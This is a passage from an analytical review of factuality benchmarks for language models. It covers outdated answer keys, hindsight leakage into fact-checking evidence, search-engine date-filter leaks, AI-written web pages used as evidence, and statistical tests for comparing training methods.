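An up-to-date answer key would therefore raise GPT-4o-mini's score relative to Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.2 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA. The TriviaQA change is negligible, but a change of 3.5 points could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

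One of the study's peer reviewers multiplied the drift score by the time-sensitive share. By this measure, between 0.82 percent (TriviaQA) and 8.77 percent (BoolQ) of each benchmark is out of date. Jiang and colleagues replied that the product understates the bias, which arises only within the time-sensitive questions. But the product is the relevant figure for interpreting a benchmark's overall score. It is also the most that a model can lose to outdated answers, because the misleading rate can't exceed the drift score. A model that knew every current answer would reach only about 93 percent on TruthfulQA, and this limit matters more as models improve.

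The share of questions that are time-sensitive is also uncertain. In samples of 500 questions, Pletenev and colleagues classed 18 percent of Natural Questions and 6 percent of TriviaQA as changeable, compared with 10.19 and 2.22 percent in the newer study. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) put the share for an open version of Natural Questions at about 16.5 percent, but this includes answers that depend on the asker's location. A broader definition includes more answers that rarely change, so doubling the share doesn't necessarily double the effect.

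Results from Pletenev and colleagues also suggest that the overall effect is small. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.9 percent of the stable questions in Natural Questions and 34.4 percent of the changeable ones. Dropping the changeable questions would raise its accuracy by one percentage point, and by less on the other five sets.

### Problems with the drift figures

Some of the measured drift may be search error. Human reviewers judged 89.52 percent of 105 retrieved answers accurate, with only moderate agreement. When the search returns a wrong answer and the key is still right, the question is counted as outdated. If 10.5 percent of retrieved answers were wrong on every benchmark, a true drift of about 30 percent on TriviaQA would be measured as 37 percent, and a true drift of 20 percent on SelfAware as 28 percent.

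The search could also have hidden some drift, because an old page can easily match an old answer key. The model was instructed to accept reasonable evidence that was not the most recent, and to reject old evidence only if it was more than a decade out of date.

Neither problem explains the 63.78 percent for BoolQ. Two unrelated sources would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions, so this figure would make the answer key less accurate about the present than random guessing. Random search errors move the measured rate towards 50 percent but not past it.

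The figure conflicts with the study's other results. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.78 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the key on 73.33 percent. These add up to 151.11 percent, so it must have matched both on at least 51.11 percent of the questions. The key and the current answer agree on those questions, so the drift can be at most 48.89 percent.

The yes-or-no format allows a closer estimate. When the key and the current answer differ, a "yes" or "no" from the model matches exactly one of them. The drift is then the share of points wrongly lost plus the share wrongly gained:

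$$\text{drift}=2\times\text{misleading rate}-\text{gap}$$

For GPT-4o-mini this gives 2 × 17.11 − 4.44 = 29.78 percent, and the results for all eight models are between 26 and 30 percent. About 4 percent of BoolQ would then be out of date, instead of nearly 9 percent.

On open questions the same formula gives a minimum, because a model's answer can also match neither. GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions imply a drift of at least 35 percent, well above the reported 24.19 percent. *SituatedQA* also suggests that the reported figure is too low. Zhang and Choi looked up the answers to 476 questions from the same source and found that 209 (44 percent) had changed between 2018 and February 2021. Their selection may have favoured questions with a history of changes.

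The judge agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time, so its mistakes probably didn't cause discrepancies this large. A copying error is possible, because the figures 63.78 and 24.19 also appear in the study as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same two benchmarks. The two ends of the published range are therefore its least reliable figures.

In the remaining figures, drift does not simply rise with a benchmark's age. TriviaQA is five years older than TruthfulQA, but their drift scores are almost the same. A benchmark's answers can be much older than its release, as with SelfAware. Drift also depends on the subject, since an office-holder changes more often than a country's largest city. Zhang and Choi found that many answers had lasted only about a year before changing, so much of the drift can happen soon after release.

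Drift scores also include answer keys that were wrong from the start. One BoolQ question asks whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the answer in the key is yes. Jiang and colleagues treat this as outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. But the accompanying passage already describes the paid, advert-free version as a separate subscription, so the key was probably never correct.

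### Old passages

BoolQ includes a passage with each question, but the results above are from tests without the passages. Adding them moved seven of the eight models closer to the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell from 2.67 to −12.22 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 4.44 to −14.89 percent, while Llama-2-7B's barely changed. Over the whole benchmark, Qwen's drop is about two points.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages make models revert to obsolete answers. Their numbers support this, but BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task correctly. The result is better evidence of how closely models follow a document than of what they learned in training. Still, a fact-checking model given an old page may follow it over newer information from its training.

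### Questions with stable answers

The simplest remedy is to ask only questions whose answers don't change. According to Bang and colleagues, SimpleQA requires this of every question, and each must also have been answerable in 2023. Amatya and colleagues still used SimpleQA in October 2026.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to create *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed questions that shared a source, near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), and questions whose sources restrict AI use of their pages. They then balanced the topics, corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources, and dropped the easiest questions.

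Their record of the process shows that changing a key can affect scores even when the facts have not changed. Resolving conflicts between sources and allowing a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4 percent. The ranges alone added 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions. For example, the old key gave 8,282 as the number of United Nations volunteers for 2019, and the new version accepts 8,333. The total gain of 4.4 points is larger than the effect of updating the key for GPT-4o-mini on four of the five older benchmarks.

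Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6, almost the same as on the original benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5 (52.3) and o3 (51.9). The selection may have affected the ranking, because Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the revised set.

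Questions with stable answers can't show whether a model's knowledge is current. A model whose training data ended in 2023 can score as well on them as one whose data ended in 2026. Haas and colleagues found that search tools bring scores on the revised benchmark close to perfect, so it is also unsuitable for testing models with web access.

### Questions with a date

Adding a date to a question can fix an answer that would otherwise change. Cheng and colleagues do this in their short-question test, alongside questions with permanent answers. Their example is "Who was the US president in 1995?" Similarly, the answer to "Which country had the most people in 2020?" will always be China.

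But a model that still puts China in first place today would get full marks on that question, because a dated question only tests whether the model gives the answer that was correct at the time.

Putting dates in questions may also test a separate skill. In Zhang and Choi's experiments, a system with access to Wikipedia gave the correct current answer to 19.5 percent of questions, but the correct previous answer to only 6.4 percent when the question began with "previously". Adding an "as of" date to questions with permanent answers lowered its accuracy from 44.2 to 28.8 percent, though the right answers were the same. Training on dated questions raised this to 39.8 percent. These systems were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect is out of date, but a benchmark with dated questions should still include undated versions of some of them as a check.

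Another option is to store the date with the question. In *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that look up documents, the right answer depends on the recorded time of the query. Its questions range from static to "real-time", such as a question about a share price that changes within seconds. A tester has to give the model both the recorded time and pages from that time, or the stored answer will be wrong for the question the model receives.

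*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) inserts the current time into the prompt instead. The prompt also instructs the model to convert words like "yesterday" into calendar dates, check the publication date of every page and prefer the latest credible update when sources conflict. This tests knowledge of the present directly, but the answer key must be correct at the moment of the test.

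### Refreshed keys

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, which keeps the same 600 questions and updates their answers. Some answers never change, others change slowly or quickly, and some questions rest on a false premise. Annotators noted the year in which each answer last changed. The project page, FreshLLMs' *FreshQA*, lists 35 dated versions from 26 February to 28 October 2024, about one a week. Updates seem to have continued for at least another year, since Wizwand's list of benchmark results, *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, includes a version dated 24 November 2025. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues drew some of their questions from FreshQA, but they still had to set aside some questions with outdated keys.

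Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, asked new questions every week instead. According to *OKBench* (2025), there were about 30 a week, taken from news quizzes. New questions avoid outdated keys, but scores can change from week to week because the questions are easier or harder. The method also depends on somebody continuing the work, and Bang and colleagues report that the regular updates ended in December 2023. *OKBench* generates questions automatically on demand to remove this dependence.

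Some benchmarks update the answer key only once. *Look It Up* (2025) started from 357 candidate questions and kept 288 whose answers had changed after the tested models' knowledge cutoff. Each question has a verified current answer, supporting sources and a list of acceptable wordings. This is a good test of whether a model searches when it needs to, but the new key will also go out of date.

Refreshing a key by machine is cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 to look up current answers to the 798 time-sensitive Natural Questions, or about six cents each. Their search was 89.52 percent accurate, so about 84 of the new answers would be wrong. A maintainer could have people check only the questions where the search result differs from the old key. That would catch most of the new errors but miss questions where both are out of date. *DeepFact* (2026) audits the key repeatedly, which can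 also correct answers that were wrong from the beginning.

An updated answer key can separate outdated answers from invented ones only if it also keeps the previous answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of outdated documents in medicine, law, code and policy, stores a current and a superseded answer for each question and labels responses as timely, superseded or unclear. Its automatic judge matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses. The two human annotators initially agreed only 76 percent of the time, so these categories aren't always easy to tell apart.

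## Evidence published after the claim

A scorer can assess whether a claim is correct by the best evidence available now, or whether it was justified by the evidence available when the model wrote it.

Checking a claim against current sources gives a different result from checking it against sources available on the response date less often than one might expect. If a response correctly named a museum director who has since left, current sources can still show who held the post on that day, so a careful scorer would accept the claim using either set of sources. The results differ when the fact stays the same but people learn something new about it.

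*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) discusses one example, the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook at first treated the claim as false and removed posts that repeated it. In May 2021 it allowed the posts again, because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A verifier limited to early reports might call the claim contradicted, while one with evidence from mid-2021 might call it unsettled. Metrics that merge these two labels would give the claim zero in both cases. But the opposite claim, that the virus had nothing to do with a laboratory, could go from supported to unsupported, which would lower the score of a text that had repeated the accepted view.

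### Correct now or justified then

Current evidence is the better choice for anyone using the text today. A patient reading about a drug needs to know whether it works, whatever the literature once suggested. Later evidence is also usually better because it includes corrections and larger studies. A scorer who ignored it would repeat mistakes like the one about ginkgo and tinnitus. Current evidence is also the better choice for selecting training data, since a model should learn the corrected fact.

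Evidence available when a claim was made is better for judging how well a person or a model handled the information they had. Suppose that, a week before an election, one model writes that the race is too close to call and another that the challenger will win. If the challenger wins, later evidence supports the second model's claim, which may have been a guess. Training on such scores would reward guessing. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, bases its rulings on "the information available at that time". Tests of automatic fact-checkers need the same limit, because in real use these systems check a claim before later evidence exists.

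The same text can score differently on the two questions. Suppose one of the seven web-supported claims in Biography A gives its subject's birthplace, and the only page that confirms it appeared a month after the model wrote the biography. Precision is 7/10 = 0.7 with current evidence. With point-in-time evidence it is 6/10 = 0.6, because the birthplace, though correct, could not yet be confirmed from the web.

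### How much later evidence helps a verifier

Lu and Setiawan measured the effect of later evidence on two collections of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) has 4,568 claims from 50 organizations. Annotators broke each claim down into questions and answered them from web pages. QuanTemp++, from *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025), has about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. People rather than language models made the claims in both collections, but the verifier's task is the same as in a factuality score.

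Lu and Setiawan used Qwen3-14B, an open model, to classify claims as supported or refuted, zero-shot (without training it for the task), from up to five pieces of evidence per claim. They tested each claim twice, once with evidence of any date and once with only evidence that demonstrably existed by the date of the claim. On AVeriTeC, removing the date limit raised accuracy from 0.782 to 0.844. The differences in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

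| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy with the date limit | Accuracy without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some dated earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

For the 1,361 claims in the first row, the date limit left the model with no evidence, so the 9.0 points measure the value of having any evidence. These claims account for about 4.9 of the 6.3 points overall. For the claims in the second row, the model had evidence both with and without the date limit. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the date limit also removed undated pages that may have been available in time.

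This bound applies only to the claims in the second row. Some of the 9.0 points may also come from later pages, but nobody can tell how many without knowing when the undated pages appeared.

The model used the evidence. Its accuracy was 75.3 percent when it had no evidence for any claim. When Lu and Setiawan told it to rely only on the supplied evidence, the macro-F1 gap between the two conditions grew from 7.9 to 9.0 points.

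On QuanTemp++, the accuracy gap was only 0.05 points and not statistically significant. The evidence that the model received without a date limit explains why:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (%) | QuanTemp++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existed by the date of the claim | 31.9 | 90.8 |
| Published after the claim | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Only an archive date, later than the claim | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| No date | 20.2 | 3.4 |

V and colleagues had already used a search engine's date filter when they collected the evidence, so the limit removed little. For 70 percent of QuanTemp++ claims, the model received identical evidence in both conditions, compared with 19 percent on AVeriTeC. The flat result therefore doesn't show that later evidence is harmless. On AVeriTeC, only 7.7 percent of the evidence is known to be later than the claim, and most of what the limit removed had no usable date.

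### Recovering publication dates

AVeriTeC doesn't record when its evidence was published, so Lu and Setiawan worked out the dates for 5,565 answers. They opened the original page, or an archived copy if that failed, and looked for a date in the web address and then in the page's code. If they found no date, they used the time when the Internet Archive copied the page.

| Source of the date | Answers | Share (%) |
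|---|---|---|
| Web address | 533 | 9.6 |
| Publication date in the page's code | 1,603 | 28.8 |
| Other date in the page's code | 96 | 1.7 |
| Archive copy only | 2,252 | 40.5 |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4 |

An archive date only proves that the page existed by then. Lu and Setiawan counted a page as earlier evidence if it was archived before the claim, but excluded it if it was archived later, because it could have been published before or after the claim. The AVeriTeC team archived the pages it used as evidence, usually well after the claims, which is probably why so few archive dates were early enough to help. Social media posts and paywalled articles often had no date at all. As a result, 54 percent of the claims had no usable earlier evidence.

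Of the 2,232 answers with a proper date, 419 (18.8 percent) were dated after the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had tried to prevent this by limiting the annotators' search tool to earlier pages, but they warned that the limit was approximate. Google estimates publication dates and sometimes gets them wrong. When the date of a claim was unknown, annotators used the date of the fact-checking article, which could be several days later.

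The recovered dates may also contain errors, since Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample by hand. When a page had several equally reliable dates, they used the earliest. A page that appeared before the claim and changed afterwards could therefore be counted as evidence from before the claim.

Evidence published after a claim does not necessarily contain new information. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) counts evidence as leaked only if it relies on a check of the same claim or contains information that was unknown when the claim appeared. One claim in the paper, from 2 March 2016, is about a Coca-Cola bottle supposedly made for the Ku Klux Klan. The paper accepts evidence from 30 March, which a strict date limit would exclude, because it reports the same incident without mentioning the false claim or its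 debunking.

### Outcomes memorized in training

A model's training data may also describe how events turned out, even if the model is given no pages published after the claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a competition in checking claims that combine text and images, allowed only evidence published before each claim. But only 22 of its test claims were newer than the January 2025 training cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

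To test for memorized outcomes, Lu and Setiawan gave 2,554 AVeriTeC claims to Qwen3-14B without evidence, first in full and then with placeholders for people, places, dates and other named things. The model gave a 1.00 probability of being true to the claim that the American rapper Kanye West was running for president in the 2020 elections, but 0.00 to the version with placeholders.

| Model | Recall on supported claims, names visible | Recall on supported claims, names hidden |
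|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 |
| GPT-2-XL (control) | 0.394 | 0.686 |

Overall accuracy barely reflected the change. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell only from 0.710 to 0.678, because the model also rejected more of the false claims, which made up 68 percent of all claims. A model that called every claim false would have scored 0.679.

Hiding names also makes a claim harder to check, even if the model hasn't memorized the outcome. To separate this effect from memorization, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL as a control, since its training data ended in December 2017, before 97.5 percent of the claims. GPT-2-XL's recall rose when they hid the names, so they attribute most of Qwen3-14B's fall to memorized outcomes.

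GPT-2-XL is a weaker control than it appears, because it was right on only 60.6 percent of the claims with names visible and so had little accuracy to lose when they were hidden. Comparing true and false claims gives better evidence. Hiding names lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence by 0.279 on true claims but only by 0.089 on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence shifted about equally on both. Qwen3-14B evidently used names to identify many true claims. The test can't show whether it learned the relevant facts from text written before or after the claim, and only learning from later text would be hindsight.

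Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove the memorized outcomes. They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal features and measured leakage, meaning how much those features revealed about later events beyond what the evidence contained. Penalizing leakage during training lowered accuracy and removed little of the leakage. Compressing the features from eight numbers to two worked better. On AVeriTeC, leakage fell from 0.168 to 0.046, and macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. The leakage measure is rough, because 41 percent of the descriptions of later events contained verdict words or negations and so may have revealed the verdict.

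Reducing the classifier's reliance on memory made the date of the evidence matter more. Later evidence initially raised its recall on supported claims by only 1.5 points. With a stronger penalty for relying on memory, the gain was 9.7 points, although results varied a good deal between training runs.

Testing only on claims newer than the training cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in the model's article with the evidence in the professional one. For between 17 percent (GPT-5.2) and 29 percent (Qwen3.5-122B) of the claims, the evidence matched closely enough for the claim to count as potentially contaminated. One of these claims, from December 2025, said that an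 English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, an event that took place in 2022.

The models could search the web in this part of the study, and they did better on the contaminated claims, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1 (for Gemini 3.0 Flash). He et al. regard this as inflation because they want to test how well models find new evidence. But much of the knowledge that helped the models is legitimate when judging whether a claim was justified at the time. For example, one model rejected a claim that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run on the grounds that he would be too young to serve, which anyone could have worked out on the day of the claim.

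Training cutoffs are also uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This may have been a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the test questions.

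### Searching with a cutoff date

Some fact-checking systems enforce a date cutoff on evidence during the search. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to decide when to search, which pages to open and when to give a verdict. The cutoff is the date the claim appeared. The search tool drops any result that is newer or has no recoverable date, and the page reader does not open such pages. Both tools also block professional fact-checking sites, which might state the verdict.

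A rule as strict as OpenFC's can remove a lot of legitimate evidence, because about 60 percent of the AVeriTeC answers that Lu and Setiawan examined had no proper publication date. Some tools don't allow a date cutoff. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) limited their own system to earlier pages but couldn't do the same for OpenAI's built-in web search, which they used for comparison.

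Search engines' date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they searched for pages from before the day it opened and collected about 100. A language model then rated how much information from after that day each page contained.

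| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The later information got through in four ways:

- Updated pages. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff but listed launches up to 2023.
- Related content. A 2016 article was unchanged, but a box beside it mentioned a missile launch from December 2023.
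- Wrong dates. A page marked as last updated in 2020 reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Missing events. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which suggested that none had broken out by 2024.

OpenFC's rule depends on a page's apparent date, so wrong dates and unnoticed updates can also make it fail. Google's filter let through more pages with later information when the cutoff was older. About 46 percent of pages contained such information for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, compared with 27 percent for 2025. Older pages have had more time to change, so the older a text is, the harder it will likely be to reconstruct what was known when it was written.

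El Lahib and colleagues also had a model make forecasts from these pages. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages that had no later information and 0.108 with pages that had major leaks. The second result is close to a worst case, because the model saw only leaking pages and each of the 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer. On average, about five pages per question had major leaks. A scorer who reads ten results per claim might see none of them, although a search engine may well rank them highly.

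Even with a perfect date filter, later knowledge can affect which old pages appear first, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Storing dated copies of pages would keep out later edits. To keep later knowledge out of the ranking too, Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword matching or an older search model, though either may find worse evidence.

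### Updating old evidence

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, deliberately include evidence published after the claim. Their fact-checking system searches for information from the date of the claim and from the present, then puts it in chronological order. If current evidence conflicts with a benchmark's label, they treat the benchmark as the likely source of the error.

They looked for such conflicts by giving the new evidence to three language models and examining every claim on which all three models' verdicts differed from the label. They found 57 cases among AVeriTeC's 500 test claims, 73 among 733 in CoverBench and 245 among 5,000 in FACTors. They attributed these to outdated evidence or missing context. Human annotators reviewed 100 of the cases and mostly preferred the new evidence.

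One of their examples shows the risk of this approach. AVeriTeC labels as true the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective in protecting the public from the coronavirus. Given new evidence from 2021 that officials later reversed their advice, all three models called the claim false. But a later reversal can't change what the Surgeon General had said before, so the original label looks right under both questions.

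When Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the conflicting cases, their system's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. This doesn't show that the new evidence is better. At 0.78, the system had 390 of 500 claims right. Deleting 57 wrong answers and nothing else gives

$$\frac{390}{500-57}=0.88$$

The same calculation reproduces the gains on CoverBench and FACTors to within rounding. Updating evidence can still correct real errors, but the verifier must be given the date the claim refers to.

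### Evidence written by language models

Later evidence increasingly includes text that language models wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They used two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites best connected to other important sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones, such as small-business sites. A scorer looking for details about an obscure person is more likely to need pages from the least connected sites.

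AI search products already cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could read. It classed about 16 percent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because the detector missed nearly a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for publishing AI text.

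Neither study measured how accurate these pages are or whether they change a verifier's verdicts. AI-written text can be correct, but it can also make a factuality check circular. If a model invents an award for a little-known painter and a website publishes the text, a verifier may later find that page and count the award as supported. In the coverage model, this raises *f*, most of all for mistakes that many models share. Restricting evidence to pages from before the response date prevents a model's answer from becoming evidence for itself, but it doesn't exclude errors that earlier models had already put on the web.

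## Comparing models when the ground truth moves

Scorers who use current evidence check this year's model against a different version of the web than they used for last year's model. The difference between two published scores therefore reflects any changes in the evidence and the scoring, as well as any real difference between the models.

FLAME, one of the five factuality training methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, shows how misleading it can be to simply subtract one score from another. FLAME's developers published FActScores for four versions of Llama-2 70B. Amatya and colleagues retrained and rescored all four.

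| Version of Llama-2 70B | Published FActScore | FActScore after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| FLAME, with both stages factuality-aware | 47.9 | 54.2 |

FLAME beats standard fine-tuning within each column. Comparing across columns would suggest that the method does harm, because the retrained standard version beats the published FLAME by 6.0 points. Some of that gap may come from the retraining, since Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that were never released.

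### Splitting a change in score

Suppose a researcher scored an old model's biographies at 0.60 in 2023 and kept the text. In 2026 a new model scores 0.65, so the published gain is 0.05. The researcher then checks the old model's biographies against the 2026 evidence, and the new model's biographies against a saved copy of the 2023 evidence.

| | Evidence from 2023 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
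| Old model's outputs | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| New model's outputs | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Let $P_{m,t}$ be the precision of model $m$'s outputs with evidence from date $t$. Adding and subtracting $P_{\text{old},t_2}$ splits the published change into a model part and an evidence part:

$$P_{\text{new},t_2}-P_{\text{old},t_1}=\underbrace{(P_{\text{new},t_2}-P_{\text{old},t_2})}_{\text{model part}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{old},t_2}-P_{\text{old},t_1})}_{\text{evidence part}}$$

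The model part is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, and the evidence part is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. On current evidence, the new model's gain is 0.10, twice the published gain of 0.05.

The researcher could also hold the 2023 evidence fixed:

$$P_{\text{new},t_2}-P_{\text{old},t_1}=\underbrace{(P_{\text{new},t_1}-P_{\text{old},t_1})}_{\text{model part}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{new},t_2}-P_{\text{new},t_1})}_{\text{evidence part}}$$

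Now the model part is −0.02 and the evidence part is 0.07. Both splits add up to 0.05, but they rank the models differently. The two model parts differ by 0.12, which is *D* from the proposed snapshot experiment, the difference between how much the two models' scores change when the evidence date changes. If the new model had scored 0.70 on the 2023 evidence, *D* would be zero and the model part would be 0.10 in both splits.

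The split with current evidence is the useful one for choosing a model today, because an old snapshot penalizes correct claims about later events. The two model parts average 0.04, but this average hides the disagreement.

The same method works for other changes. If the verifier also changed, the researcher can rescore the old outputs once with the new evidence and once more with the new verifier, though the size of the effect attributed to each change again depends on the order. Changed prompts are harder to handle because the old model has to be run again on the new ones. Amatya and colleagues report that using LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026, instead of the 2024 set, shifted scores by about 19 points for the same model.

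Rescoring also adds noise. The researcher should score the old outputs twice on unchanged evidence before attributing a drop of 0.05 to the evidence.

### Five training methods on a common benchmark

Scoring every model with one procedure avoids most of these problems. Amatya and colleagues did this for the five training methods and their shared base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the last three columns of the table, † marks a statistically significant difference from the base model.

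| Model | SimpleQA, correct (%) | TruthfulQA, correct (%) | Biographies, precision | Biographies, F1@20 after relevance filter | General instructions, F1@19 after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4 | 41.6 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 0.343 | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 0.281† | 0.291† | 0.500 |
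| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 0.342 | 0.342† | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 0.374 | 0.036† | 0.012† |

On the standard scores, no method was significantly better than the base model on any of the four prompt sets. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because it wrote almost nothing, averaging 0.4 supported claims per response. After the relevance filter, its lead in precision became statistically significant, but its F1@20 was by far the lowest.

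The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 in filtered F1@20, which disappears at *K* = 23. This gain is also doubtful because two training runs of nearly the same method differed by almost as much. Amatya and colleagues had earlier trained FactGRPO without the relevance term in its reward. On the 488 biographies that both versions answered, the earlier version scored 0.357 and the later one 0.343.

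Amatya and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices affected the scores more than the training methods did. This is true of long answers. Among the models that answered at length, precision on biographies stayed within 7 points of the base model, while checking against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered it by about 20 points. The conclusion is less true of short answers, because FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, while changing the judge moved accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Also, a scoring choice that moves every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between models.

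The study doesn't show that the methods are useless. The researchers tested one small base model on English prompts, trained small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole model, and relied on single runs with reduced budgets. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11 percent of the original number. Its developers had reported a rise in biography precision from 25.9 to 47.1 percent, whereas the shorter run raised it from 35.8 to 36.9 percent. Before the evaluation, Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain than the developers reported.

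### Testing whether a difference could be chance

For the long answers, Amatya and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much a difference depends on the particular prompts in the test:

1. For each prompt, subtract the base model's score from the trained model's score.
2. Draw a random sample of these differences, as large as the original set, allowing repeats. Calculate the average.
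3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95 percent of the averages as the confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

Pairing helps because an obscure subject lowers both models' scores, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. For two models with scores $A$ and $B$ on the same prompts,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

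Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts and a correlation of 0.8. With 490 prompts, a paired test could detect a difference in mean score of about 0.014. If each model had answered its own set of 490 prompts, the difference would have to be about 0.031 to be detected.

In an initial unpaired comparison, the published FactAlign model scored 2.72 points of F1@100 higher than its base model, a gap that scoring noise alone could have produced. Scoring both models together on the same 190 prompts gave a gain of 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15. Because this interval excludes zero, the paired comparison is good evidence of a gain.

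Short answers are either correct or not, so Amatya and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They compared FactGRPO's final model with the version before reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, 38 answers changed from incorrect to correct and 42 from correct to incorrect. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 74 percent of the time.

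Testing several methods also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of five methods had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Amatya and colleagues applied Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails.

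This may be why FactGRPO's result on SimpleQA doesn't count as a gain, although it got 52 questions right and the base model got 34. Suppose both models got the same 17 questions right. FactGRPO would then have answered 35 questions correctly that the base model missed, and missed 17 that the base model got right, for a p-value of about 0.02. That would be significant in a single test, but not after correcting for multiple tests.

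These tests cover only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. They don't measure how the result would change with another training run or evidence from another year. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate.

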